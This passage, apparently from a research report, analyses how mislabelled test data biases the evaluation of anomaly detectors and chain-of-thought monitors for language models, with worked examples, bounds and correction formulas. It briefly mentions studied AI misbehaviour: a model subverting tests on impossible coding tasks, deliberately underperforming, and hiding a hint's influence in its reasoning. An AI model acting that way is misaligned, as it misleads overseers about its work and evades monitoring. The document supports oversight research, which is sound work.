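The detector and the labelling method can also make errors on the same inputs because some anomalies are hard for any method to detect. Suppose another test set has 100 anomalous and 100 normal inputs. Half of the anomalies are blatant, and the detector scores them above every normal input. The other half are subtle and get the same distribution of scores as normal inputs. The true AUROC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 0.75.

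Now suppose a judge labels the inputs and misses all the subtle anomalies but no others. The test set then has 50 recorded anomalies, all blatant, and 150 recorded-normal inputs. The detector scores every recorded anomaly above every recorded-normal input, so its measured AUROC is 1.0. If the judge had missed a random half of the anomalies instead, the detector's measured AUROC would be about 0.67. A perfect detector, which also catches the 50 subtle anomalies, would have a measured AUROC of only 0.83 under the first judge, because those anomalies are labeled normal.

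The derivation for random errors divided the pairs into four kinds, according to which mechanism had really produced each output. Only two kinds occur in each of these examples, and the assumed chances are wrong for both:

| Example | Pair, by true class | Share of pairs | Chance of the right order if errors are random | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cue | anomalous and normal | ½ | 0.83 | 1 |
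| Shared cue | normal and normal | ½ | 0.50 | 1 |
| Hard cases | anomalous and normal | ⅔ | 0.75 | 1 |
| Hard cases | anomalous and anomalous | ⅓ | 0.50 | 1 |

A pair is in the "right order" when the example recorded as anomalous scores higher. Santilli and colleagues use the same four kinds of pair to derive the general rule that measured AUROC is too high when label errors tend to agree with the detector's scores, and too low when they tend to go against them. The size of the error in AUROC depends on the detector, so the ranking of detectors can change.

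*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al.) includes an extreme case among its limitations. A model might always use a mechanism that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only to questions that people cannot check. A judge who checks answers would then record every checkable case as normal.

### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Sometimes they later get a better reference, which shows how much the first comparison missed.

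Dental X-rays are an example. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image as the program, or their origin was unclear. One commercial platform had a sensitivity (detection rate) of 92.3% when scored against readings of the same image, but 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations may have used different patients and software versions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

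Both kinds of failure are plausible here. The program and the readers rely on the same X-ray, and the lesions it hides are mostly small. In one simulation, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible if they were smaller than 1 mm at the incisors or 3 mm at the molars. When researchers compared images of cadaver teeth with tissue sections, a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the lesions and a three-dimensional scan showed 89%. Labels from the same image can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on how the program's errors relate to the readers' errors, which can't be determined from one image alone. Alkhattab and Bokhary don't conclude that such labels always inflate accuracy.

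The constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* also has a version with correlated errors, which illustrates how large the effect can be. In the example, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The reference test finds 100 of them and the new test finds 160. The columns below differ only in that one adds a correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' results among the diseased patients.

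| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| New test finds, of the 100 the reference found | 80 | 96 |
| New test finds, of the 100 the reference missed | 80 | 64 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 96% |
| Measured specificity | 82.2% | 84.0% |

The new test finds the same number of patients in both columns. With correlated errors, more of them are patients the reference also found, and only those count towards measured sensitivity. Measured specificity is below the true 90% in both columns.

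Wrongly recorded positives can also inflate the measured detection rate. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes a classifier that gets 80% of each class right and a reference set with 180 recorded positives, 90 of which are really negative. If the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, it flags 72 of the real positives and 18 of the mislabeled negatives, for a measured detection rate of 50%. At the opposite extreme, it flags all 90 mislabeled negatives, and the measured rate rises to 90%. Its true accuracy could be the same in both cases, since it wrongly flags 180 negatives in total either way.

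Comparisons between tests are safer, unless the tests differ in how strongly their errors correlate with the reference's. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The detector that reads names and the perfect detector differ in this way.

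Corrections that assume independent errors don't solve the problem. All the correction methods in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when errors were correlated. Latent class models, which estimate the accuracy of several tests from their patterns of agreement, have the same weakness if they assume independence. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that these models' estimates become more biased as the tests become more dependent.

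### The persona-model experiments

The largest set of experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection in language models has the same structure as the shared-cue example. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and their collaborators trained "quirky" models that answer differently depending on a name in the prompt, and labelled each prompt by that name.

Mallen and colleagues built twelve sets of yes-or-no questions and trained a model to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On hemisphere questions, he says a city is in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. On sentiment questions, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Bob's rules often give the correct answer by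 chance, so the two personas agree on many questions.

The researchers fitted the detectors to Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. They tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's prompts labelled anomalous and Alice's normal. AUROC averaged up to 0.95 and was close to 1 on nearly all the datasets where the model had clearly learned two ways of answering.

To make it harder for detectors to succeed by recognizing the name alone, Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the twelve remaining names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob. With the same detector on the Mistral model, performance fell or failed to improve on every dataset except modular addition, and on many it fell a lot.

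This strongly suggests that the earlier detectors used the name, but the new labels still depend on names. To answer as trained, the model has to sort the names into two groups. A detector can detect that sorting whether or not the model then uses Bob's rule.

The next table gives the results by dataset. The first column is for one detector from the original experiments. Each of the other columns gives either an average over many detectors or the result for the best detector fitted only to trusted inputs. The columns use different detectors and models, so the drop from the first column to the second doesn't measure the effect of adding names.

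| Dataset | One name each | 16 names, Mistral: mean | Mistral: best | 16 names, Llama: mean | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | – | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Language inference (NLI) | 0.993 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.83 | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.999 | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Hemisphere | 0.997 | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
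| Addition | 0.94 | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1 | 0.878 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

A separate problem with the SciQ results is that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The trusted and test sets therefore differed greatly in a way unrelated to Bob.

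Interpreting the other low scores requires knowing whether the model had learned Bob's rule at all. The researchers measured this with a "quirkiness" score. They gave the model a question under an Alice-like name and checked how much better it predicted Alice's answer than Bob's, then gave it the question under a Bob-like name and checked how much better it predicted Bob's answer than Alice's. Johnston and colleagues average the two differences, while EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* takes the smaller one. Taking the smaller one is stricter, because differences of 2 and −0.5 would average 0.75, which looks adequate even though the model failed on one persona.

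Llama scored below zero on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere by the stricter measure. If Llama hardly ever used Bob's rule on those datasets, nearly all the examples labeled anomalous were actually normal, and even an excellent detector would have had a measured AUROC of about 0.5. The low AUROCs on these datasets are therefore poor evidence against the detectors.

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded models that had not learned the behaviour: both models on a dataset about book authors, Mistral on modular addition, and Llama on SciQ and Hemisphere. Yet their results include the last three, which affects the comparison between models. Over the ten datasets in the table, Mistral's means average 0.80 and Llama's average 0.71. Without the three datasets on which Llama scored below zero, the averages are 0.84 and 0.80, so the gap shrinks by more than half.

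Modular addition on Mistral is the most suspicious result. Quirkiness was low, meaning the model's answers hardly differed between the two groups of names, but the detectors averaged 0.878 and the best separated the groups almost perfectly, at 0.999. It would explain this if the detectors were reading the name, but the model may also have used Bob's mechanism without much visible effect, because it was bad at the task under either name. In the original experiments, a classifier trained on the correct answers reached an AUROC of only 0.60 on Alice's hard modular sums, averaged over models.

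On Sentiment, by contrast, quirkiness was high, so the name clearly changed the answers, but the mean AUROC was 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama. Label errors are a less likely explanation here, and most detectors probably missed a real difference in mechanism. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.975 on Mistral, but it also had access to the unlabelled test inputs. Llama also learned the behaviour on Population, where the mean AUROC was 0.494. EleutherAI concluded that models could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave work on the methods a lower priority.

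EleutherAI also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob agree and questions where they disagree, and reports these figures for Mistral. The activation detector uses the model's internal activity, and the attribution detector uses the estimated effect of each attention head on the answer.

| Dataset | Activations: agree | Activations: disagree | Attribution: agree | Attribution: disagree |
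|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.848 | 0.940 |
| NLI | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.930 | 0.989 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.970 |

When the personas agree, the answer doesn't show which persona gave it, so a high AUROC on those questions rules out a detector that only detects wrong answers. A detector that relies only on the persona's name could still score well there, and it would do equally well when the personas disagree. The activation detector does equally well on both kinds of question, but so would a perfect detector. The attribution detector does better when the personas disagree, so it probably uses more than the name. When the personas agree, the answers also can't be used to check the labels.

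None of these experiments recorded which mechanism ran on each prompt, so they cannot show what share of the labels were wrong or how strongly the errors were related to the scores. Quirkiness is an average over a whole dataset, so a middling value might mean that Bob's rule ran on half the prompts or ran weakly on all of them.

Causal intervention might provide better labels. EleutherAI replaced parts of the model's activity on an Alice prompt with activity from the matching Bob prompt, and found a connection between two late layers that seemed to play a large role in switching personas on several datasets. Even so, the labels might not be clean. EleutherAI suggests that the model may work out both answers on every prompt and choose between them at the end, in which case the mechanism would differ only in the last step.

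### How far a fixed number of errors can move AUROC

An evaluator who doesn't know how the errors relate to the scores can assume the worst case. For test sets with equally large classes, Amit and colleagues (July 2026) give the largest possible shift in AUROC as 2e/N when e of the N labels are wrong. Their average shift for random errors is (e/N) × |2T − 1|, where T is the true AUROC. For a perfect detector with 10% of labels wrong, the largest shift is 0.20 and the average is 0.10.

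The average follows from the effect of a single wrong label. A random anomalous input scores, on average, above a share T of the N/2 normal inputs. If the test set lists it as normal, those T × N/2 wins are lost. It is then paired with the other anomalous inputs, and about half of them score above it, which adds about N/4 wins. The net loss is (N/4)(2T − 1) wins out of N²/4 pairs, or (2T − 1)/N for each error.

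The theorem slightly misstates this result by calling it the average size of the shift. The proof calculates the size of the average shift, in which upward and downward shifts cancel. In the earlier six-input example, mislabelling one of the three anomalous inputs lowers AUROC by 0.08 on average, but the average distance from the true value is 0.19. The formula therefore understates how far off a single small test set is likely to be, especially for a detector with an AUROC near 0.5, where it gives zero.

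The worst-case bound is correct, but its proof considers only one wrong label and multiplies the result by e. A short argument covers any number of errors. Let each class have n inputs, giving n² pairs. Each input belongs to n pairs, so changing e labels affects at most e × n of them. The other pairs keep their results, and the total number of pairs cannot rise above n², so their contribution to AUROC cannot fall. AUROC can therefore drop by at most en/n² = e/n, or 2e/N, where N = 2n is the total number of inputs. Reversing the order of the scores gives the same limit for a rise.

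The bound doesn't apply when the classes differ in size. Suppose a perfect detector scores 20 anomalous and 980 normal inputs, and the lowest-scoring normal input is mislabeled as anomalous. AUROC falls from 1 to 20/21, or about 0.95, whereas the bound would allow a drop of only 0.002.

### Bounding a score by flipping labels

An evaluator can find the exact limits for a particular test set, whatever its class sizes, by flipping the labels that would do the most damage. Rank all the inputs by score, with 1 for the lowest, and give tied inputs their average rank. If m inputs are labelled anomalous and k normal, and R is the sum of the anomalous inputs' ranks, then

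AUROC = (R − m(m + 1)/2) ÷ (m × k)

Flipping a label doesn't change any ranks. Once the evaluator has decided how many labels to flip in each direction, m and k are also fixed, so AUROC depends only on R. This makes the search simple:

1. For the lowest possible AUROC, relabel the highest-scoring recorded anomalies as normal and the lowest-scoring recorded-normal inputs as anomalous.
2. For the highest, relabel the lowest-scoring recorded anomalies and the highest-scoring recorded-normal inputs.
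3. Repeat this for every division of the allowed errors between the two groups, including smaller numbers of errors, and keep the extremes.

For a made-up test set with 100 recorded anomalies, 100 recorded-normal inputs, no tied scores and a measured AUROC of 1.0, the lower limits are:

| Labels that may be wrong | Lowest possible true AUROC |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.56 |

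The limits become narrower if the evaluator knows which labels can be wrong. If exactly 50 of the recorded anomalies are really normal and all the recorded-normal labels are correct, the lowest possible AUROC is 0.67 instead of 0.56. The detector that reads names gives all the recorded anomalies the same score, so its true AUROC must be 0.83 whichever 50 are wrong. In the example with subtle anomalies, 50 of the 150 recorded-normal inputs are anomalous, and the limits are 0.5 and 1. The true value of 0.75 is halfway between them, but the evaluator could not learn this from the recorded labels.

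The same method works for a detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 recorded anomalies, and up to 10 labels in the test set are wrong. In the worst case, 10 inputs recorded as normal are really anomalies that the detector missed, and its detection rate is 80/110, or 73%. In the best case, 10 of the 20 recorded anomalies it didn't flag are really normal, and the rate is 80/90, or 89%.

To compare two detectors, the evaluator should flip the same labels for both. Subtracting limits computed separately for each detector would allow an input to be anomalous for one and normal for the other, which makes the range of possible differences too wide. To test whether detector P's lead over Q could disappear, the evaluator should relabel the recorded anomalies that P ranks higher than Q does by the most, and the recorded-normal inputs that P ranks lower than Q does by the most. If P still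 leads for every allowed division of the errors between these two groups, it is better on this test set however the errors relate to the scores.

Wide limits are a reason to recheck labels, but rechecking only those that disagree with the detector (high-scoring inputs recorded as normal and low-scoring inputs recorded as anomalous) leaves errors that favour the detector in the test set. Correcting the errors found this way will nearly always raise AUROC. In the example with subtle anomalies, this check would find nothing to correct, because the detector and the judge had overlooked the same 50 inputs. In a random sample of the recorded-normal inputs, about one in three would be a hidden anomaly.

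## Estimating the share of wrong labels and correcting the score

If label errors are score-independent, an evaluator can calculate the true scores from the measured ones using the contamination rates α and β, the shares of wrong labels among recorded anomalies and recorded-normal inputs respectively. The calculation is easy, but the result depends heavily on these rates, and evaluators rarely know either. They can estimate or bound the rates by checking a sample of labels with a stronger method, by subtracting the errors expected by chance, or by comparing the scores of recorded anomalies with those of trusted inputs.

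### The correction formulas

Solving the formula for measured AUROC gives

**true AUROC = ½ + (measured AUROC − ½) ÷ (1 − α − β)**

Let D be the measured detection rate and F the measured false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Solving their two equations together gives

**true detection rate = [(1 − β)D − αF] ÷ (1 − α − β)**

**true false-alarm rate = [(1 − α)F − βD] ÷ (1 − α − β)**

For the Gemma prompts, with α = 0.26 and β = 0.10, correcting the measured rates of 60.5% and 12.5% gives 80% and 5%. Menon and colleagues write the last two formulas as a matrix inverse.

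The next table shows how a measured AUROC of 0.80 changes with α when β is 0.05.

| α | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.05 |

The steps get larger because the divisor shrinks as α grows. An evaluator who estimates α as 0.3 when it is 0.1 would report that a fairly good detector is near-perfect.

The corrected value in the last row is impossible, since AUROC cannot exceed 1. This means that the estimate of α or β is too high, that the label errors depend on the score, or that the measured AUROC is high by chance. The label errors depend on the score for the detector that only reads the persona's name. Its measured AUROC is 1.0 with α = 0.5 and β = 0, so the formula gives 1.5. A corrected value below 1 is only weak evidence that label errors don't depend on the score, because milder dependence can inflate the value without pushing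 it above 1.

Corrected false-alarm rates are even more fragile at strict thresholds. Suppose all the recorded anomalies are correct, and a detector has a measured detection rate of 50% at a measured false-alarm rate of 1%. If β is 1%, the true false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. If β is 2%, the true rate is zero, and if β is 3%, the formula gives a negative number.

Jain and colleagues tested the correction on twelve datasets in which 0%, 5% or 25% of the labelled positives were wrong and a large unlabelled group served as the negatives. When they used the true shares of wrong labels, the corrected AUROC was close to the real one at every noise level. Using estimated shares did not make it significantly worse overall, but it became unreliable as the error in the estimates grew, and it tended to be too high. Correcting the true and false positive rates at every threshold and then measuring the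 area under the rebuilt curve worked better than correcting AUROC directly.

### Auditing a random sample of labels

The most direct way to estimate α is to relabel a random sample of the recorded anomalies with a more reliable method and calculate the fraction that are normal. Relabeling a separate random sample of inputs recorded as normal gives an estimate of β, the fraction that are anomalous. Whoever relabels the inputs should not see the recorded label or the detector's score, since either could influence borderline decisions.

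An exact binomial interval contains every error share α under which the observed number of errors would not be too unlikely. If α were 3%, a sample of 100 inputs would contain no errors about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Finding no errors in 100 inputs therefore still allows an α of about 3%. For a sample of n inputs with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. The usual two-sided 95% interval extends slightly further, to 3.6% when n is 100.

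| Errors found | 95% interval for α | A measured AUROC of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0–3.6% | 0.82–0.83 |
| 5 of 100 | 1.6–11.3% | 0.82–0.86 |
| 10 of 100 | 4.9–17.6% | 0.83–0.89 |
| 20 of 100 | 12.7–29.2% | 0.86–0.96 |
| 80 of 400 | 16.2–24.3% | 0.88–0.92 |

The last column holds β at 0.05 and leaves out the sampling error in the measured AUROC, so a full interval would be wider. An audit of 100 is enough when there are few errors, but at an error share of 20% it can't distinguish a good detector from an excellent one.

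Strict false-alarm limits require much larger audits of the recorded-normal group. If a sample of 100 contains no wrong labels, β could still be anywhere from 0 to 3%, a range that covers all three cases in the false-alarm example above. Ruling out a β above 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no wrong labels found. In the made-up test set where 50 of 9,075 recorded-normal inputs are anomalous, a sample of 100 would miss all 50 more often than not.

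Finding a stronger method is harder. One candidate is to rerun the model many times on edited prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such experiments to test explanations of language models' behaviour. It selects true and false claims that an edit changes a behaviour, using thresholds of 15 and 50 percentage points for the change in the behaviour's rate. Across five sets of candidate tests, a reproducibility check kept only 30% to 60% of the tests, and a confounding check then removed 6% to 10% of those that remained.

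An audit with similar filters would leave many inputs undecided. Dropping them could bias the estimate, because they are probably also the inputs that were hard for the original labelling method to label. It is safer to calculate the share of errors twice, counting the undecided inputs first as correct and then as errors. If an audit of 100 recorded anomalies finds 6 errors and leaves 40 inputs undecided, the share of errors in the sample is between 6% and 46%.

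For models that write out their reasoning, *Thought Branches* (2025) describes another candidate method. The method restarts the model from different points in its reasoning to find where a hint begins to shift the distribution of final answers. This takes many runs per input, which is practical for an audit of a few hundred inputs but perhaps not for a whole test set.

In a few settings, the design of the task makes the label nearly certain. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used mathematics and physics problems for which human experts had listed every known route to the answer and other experts had checked the lists. If the model gives a correct answer that is hard to guess, it almost certainly used one of those routes. A wrong answer is uninformative, because the model may have taken a valid route and made an arithmetic mistake. They also used impossible coding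 tasks, where passing the tests proves that the model subverted them.

Such cases are not a random sample of anyone's test set, so they can't give α directly. They can, however, measure how often the audit itself goes wrong. If the audit misses a share m of the wrong labels and overturns a share w of the correct ones, then

share of labels overturned = α(1 − m) + (1 − α)w

Suppose m is 10%, w is 5% and the audit overturns 22% of the labels. Then α is (0.22 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or 0.20. This estimate assumes that the audit is as accurate on real inputs as on the constructed ones, which are probably easier.

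Agreement between two automated judges is a poor substitute for an audit, because both can make the same mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) relied on such agreement to validate labels for whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint, but its two judging procedures disagreed. On the same 10,276 cases, one found an acknowledgement in 69.7% and the other in 82.6%, so at least 12.9% of the cases got a wrong label from one of the two. For hints that cite an expert's opinion, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%.

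With a reliable audit method, the evaluator can also test whether label errors are independent of the detector's scores, by comparing the scores of normal inputs wrongly recorded as anomalies with those of audited inputs correctly recorded as normal. If the mislabelled inputs score clearly higher, the correction formulas don't apply, but the evaluator can still get a valid AUROC from the audited inputs alone by weighting each one by the number of test inputs it represents. This estimate is noisier than the corrected one.

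### Subtracting chance

Some labelling methods produce a predictable number of errors by coincidence. In a common test of language models, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that names a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, they record that the model used the hint. But models sometimes switch answers for unrelated reasons.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured this. Randomness and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt made models switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time, while most cues made reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time. Suppose 20% of answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is present, and 5% would switch to it without the hint. Then up to 5 in every 20 of the "used the hint" labels are wrong, so α is at most 0.25. In general, if p₁ is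 the rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it,

**α ≤ p₀ ÷ p₁**

Across Chua and Evans's ranges, this limit runs from 3% (1/30) to 50% (5/10). The true share may be lower, because only random switches to the hinted option create wrong labels.

Sampling at temperature zero, which means always choosing the model's most probable next word, doesn't remove the problem. Guan and colleagues observe that earlier hint studies typically sampled deterministically, and they cite Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* as an example. Chua and Evans also sampled at temperature zero, and their models still switched at random.

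Measuring p₀ requires at least two runs without the hint, since one run can't show how often the answer changes by itself. Young ran each of 12 models on each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and counted every switch to the hinted option as influence. The models' average switch rates ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%. If 5% of answers would have switched to that option anyway, up to 25% of the influence labels would be wrong for the least susceptible model and up to 11% for the most susceptible one.

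The hinted runs also provide a rough check on p₀. If a model first answers A and the hint names B, a switch to C or D can't come from following the hint. If random switches are equally likely to land on each of the three other options, chance switches to B should be half as common as switches to C and D combined. This estimate will be wrong if B is an unusually plausible answer. If switches to C and D are much more common with the hint than in repeated runs without it, the added text is making the answers less stable and p₀ is too low. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length to the prompt without the hint would help.

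Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers are ones the model would not have given without the hint. The proof needs very few assumptions. The two sets of runs must differ only in the hint, but the hint may push some answers away from the hinted option, and the outcomes with and without the hint need not be independent. The bound doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong.

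A constructed example from Guan and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. Without a hint, a model guesses at random among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. Subtraction gives an α of at most 0.25/0.85, or 29%, but the model guessed in only 0.05/0.85, or 6%, of the runs where it was given the hint and picked the hinted option. The bound is loose because in some runs where the model followed the hint, it would have guessed the hinted option anyway. An evaluator of anomaly detectors would count those runs as anomalous because the hint determined the answer, as the string in front of 78 + 92 may determine the answer to that sum.

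The bound on α also limits the true detection rate, even if label errors depend on the score. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of the answers recorded as using the hint, and α is at most 0.25. If the monitor flagged none of the chance switches, its true detection rate could be as high as 0.60/0.75, or 80%. If it flagged all of them, the rate could be as low as (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 47%. Fu and colleagues derive both limits and show that the choice between them can change a conclusion. When they trained one small model to describe the influence of hints more openly, its monitorability score on one task rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit but fell by 6.22 using the lower limit.

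It is better to design the test so that few answers match the hint by chance than to subtract the chance matches afterward. A model that can't answer a question may guess the hinted option. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, kept only questions that the model could usually answer correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this roughly halved the rate of apparent hint-following when the hint was a puzzle that the model had to solve, but hardly changed it for plain hints. *CRoS* (2026) also uses open-ended questions, where a chance match with a specific wrong answer is unlikely. When p₀ is zero, every answer that matches the hint must be due to the hint, so each individual label is reliable.

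Subtraction can fail badly in small samples. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an error in their earlier analysis. They had run each question a limited number of times with and without an intervention, then kept the questions where the measured effect was positive. If an intervention does nothing, about half of the questions pass this filter by chance. Keeping only large effects doesn't fully solve this, because the remaining estimates are too high on average.

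To fix this, they randomly split the runs for each question, using 60% to decide whether the effect is large enough to keep the question (more than 1.96 standard errors above zero) and the rest to estimate the effect. In a test of whether a model deliberately underperformed, monitorability appeared to fall late in training under the old filter. With the new filter, too few questions remained after about step 600 to report any result. The apparent decline came mostly from questions on which the model was not deliberately underperforming.

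### Estimating a mixture from the scores

An evaluator with no stronger method and no comparison runs can still use the distribution of scores to put an upper bound on α. Suppose 50% of trusted inputs score below some threshold, but only 12% of the recorded anomalies do. If the normal inputs among the recorded anomalies score like trusted inputs, half of them fall below the threshold. That half makes up a fraction 0.50α of the recorded anomalies, which can't exceed 0.12, so α is at most 0.12/0.50, or 0.24.

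Every threshold gives such a limit, and the smallest limit is the most informative. The next table uses made-up counts for 1,000 trusted inputs and 500 recorded anomalies.

| Trusted inputs below threshold | Recorded anomalies below threshold | Limit on α |
|---|---|---|
| 900 (90%) | 150 (30%) | 0.33 |
| 500 (50%) | 60 (12%) | 0.24 |
| 100 (10%) | 11 (2.2%) | 0.22 |
| 10 (1%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |

Finding no recorded anomalies below the threshold in the last row doesn't show that the labels are perfect, because we would expect only about one even if α were 0.22. With finite samples, taking the smallest ratio without allowing for sampling error will often underestimate α.

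Blanchard and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the smallest ratio over all possible regions is the largest share of normal inputs that the recorded anomalies could contain. This share equals α only under a condition they call irreducibility, which means that no portion of the true anomaly distribution looks exactly like the normal distribution. Roughly, there must be some region where normal inputs occur and true anomalies almost never do.

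Anomalies that vary more than normal inputs can violate this condition. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve, and anomalous scores follow one that is twice as wide and centred two normal standard deviations higher. Even if every label is correct, the smallest ratio is 0.26. If the centre is instead four standard deviations higher, the smallest ratio falls to 0.03.

Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give the size of the error:

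estimate = α + (1 − α) × overlap

The overlap is the largest share of the true anomalies that could be indistinguishable from a random sample of normal inputs. If α is 0.10 and the overlap is 0.20, the estimate is 0.28.

Estimating α from the detector's own scores can therefore badly inflate its corrected AUROC. In the earlier example, the detector scores half of the anomalies like normal inputs and has a true AUROC of 0.75. Even if all the labels are correct, the overlap is 0.5, so a mixture estimate from the detector's scores puts α at 0.5. The corrected AUROC is then ½ + 0.25/0.5 = 1.0, a perfect score, because the correction treats every anomaly that the detector missed as a label error.

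A mixture estimate from the detector's own scores should therefore serve only as an upper limit on α, which makes the corrected AUROC an upper limit too. Other features of the input may give a tighter limit if they separate the two mechanisms better than the detector does.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for evaluators who have reliable labels for some region of the data. In the example with an estimate of 0.28, suppose the 1,000 recorded anomalies consist of 100 normal inputs, 180 subtle anomalies that look normal, and 720 obvious anomalies. An expert finds that about 36% of the 280 normal-looking inputs are truly normal. The evaluator keeps each of the 280 with probability 36%, which leaves about 100 of them and 820 inputs in total. The mixture estimate for the remaining inputs is 100/820, and multiplying it by the fraction kept, 820/1,000, gives the correct α of 0.10. If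 the expert can say only that at most half are normal, the estimate is 0.14, which is still much better than 0.28.

The method also needs normal test inputs to resemble trusted ones. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) states the usual assumption for estimating class shares in new data, which is that the proportions of the classes may change but the distribution within each class stays the same. Mallen and colleagues deliberately violate this assumption in their experiments by using easy questions as trusted data and hard questions as test data.

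Suppose hard normal questions tend to score higher, so that only 20% of them fall below the threshold instead of 50%. The 12% of recorded anomalies below it then allow an α of up to 0.12/0.20, or 0.60, so the supposed maximum of 0.24 is wrong. The recorded-normal test inputs would reveal the problem. If only about 20% of these inputs scored below the threshold and the trusted inputs were a fair comparison, at least 60% of the recorded normals would have to be mislabelled anomalies. A shift in difficulty is a more plausible explanation.

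One way around the shift is to compare the two recorded groups in the test set with each other, since both contain hard questions. The recorded-normal group may contain anomalies, but Blanchard and colleagues show how to allow for this. Let A be the largest share of the recorded-normal distribution that fits inside the recorded-anomalous one, and B the largest share that fits the other way round. Then

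α = A(1 − B) ÷ (1 − AB) and β = B(1 − A) ÷ (1 − AB)

For example, if A is 0.21 and B is 0.06, α is 0.20 and β is 0.05. These formulas are valid only if irreducibility holds in both directions and the mislabelled inputs resemble the correctly labelled inputs of their true class.

Menon and colleagues reach the same quantities by training a classifier to predict the recorded label. Consider the judge who wrongly labels 5% of normal inputs and 10% of anomalous ones. Even an obviously normal input has a 5% chance of being recorded as anomalous, and an obvious anomaly has a 90% chance. A good classifier's predicted probabilities should therefore range from 0.05 to 0.90, and the ends of this range reveal the flip rates. If r is the share of inputs recorded as anomalous,

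α = min × (max − r) ÷ [r × (max − min)]

In the made-up test set with 5% anomalies, r is 0.0925, and the formula gives the correct α of 0.51.

They recommend using a flexible classifier, measuring the range of its predictions on fresh data, and using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum, which are sensitive to outliers. In their experiments, the estimates were only mildly biased at low noise levels but varied more at high ones. This method also fails when the classifier can't distinguish some anomalies from normal inputs. If it can't classify any input with confidence, its predictions will cover a narrow range even when every label is correct, and the evaluator will mistake the classifier's weakness for label noise.

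### Automated label cleaning

Some programs try to find individual wrong labels so that an evaluator can correct or remove them. Blanchard and colleagues note that many such methods assume wrong labels tend to belong to outliers. This is a poor assumption for testing anomaly detectors, because their scores also measure how far an input lies from the normal ones. When the cleaning program flags an input labelled normal as an outlier, the detector may well have raised a false alarm on the same input, and relabelling it as anomalous turns that false alarm into a success.

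Cleaning can add errors to a test set that has none. In the example with 50 subtle and 50 obvious anomalies, the subtle ones look normal in the internal activity that the detector reads. If a cleaning program read the same activity and relabelled them as normal, the detector's measured AUROC would rise from the true 0.75 to 1.0. The evaluator might conclude that cleaning had worked, although the program had introduced 50 errors.

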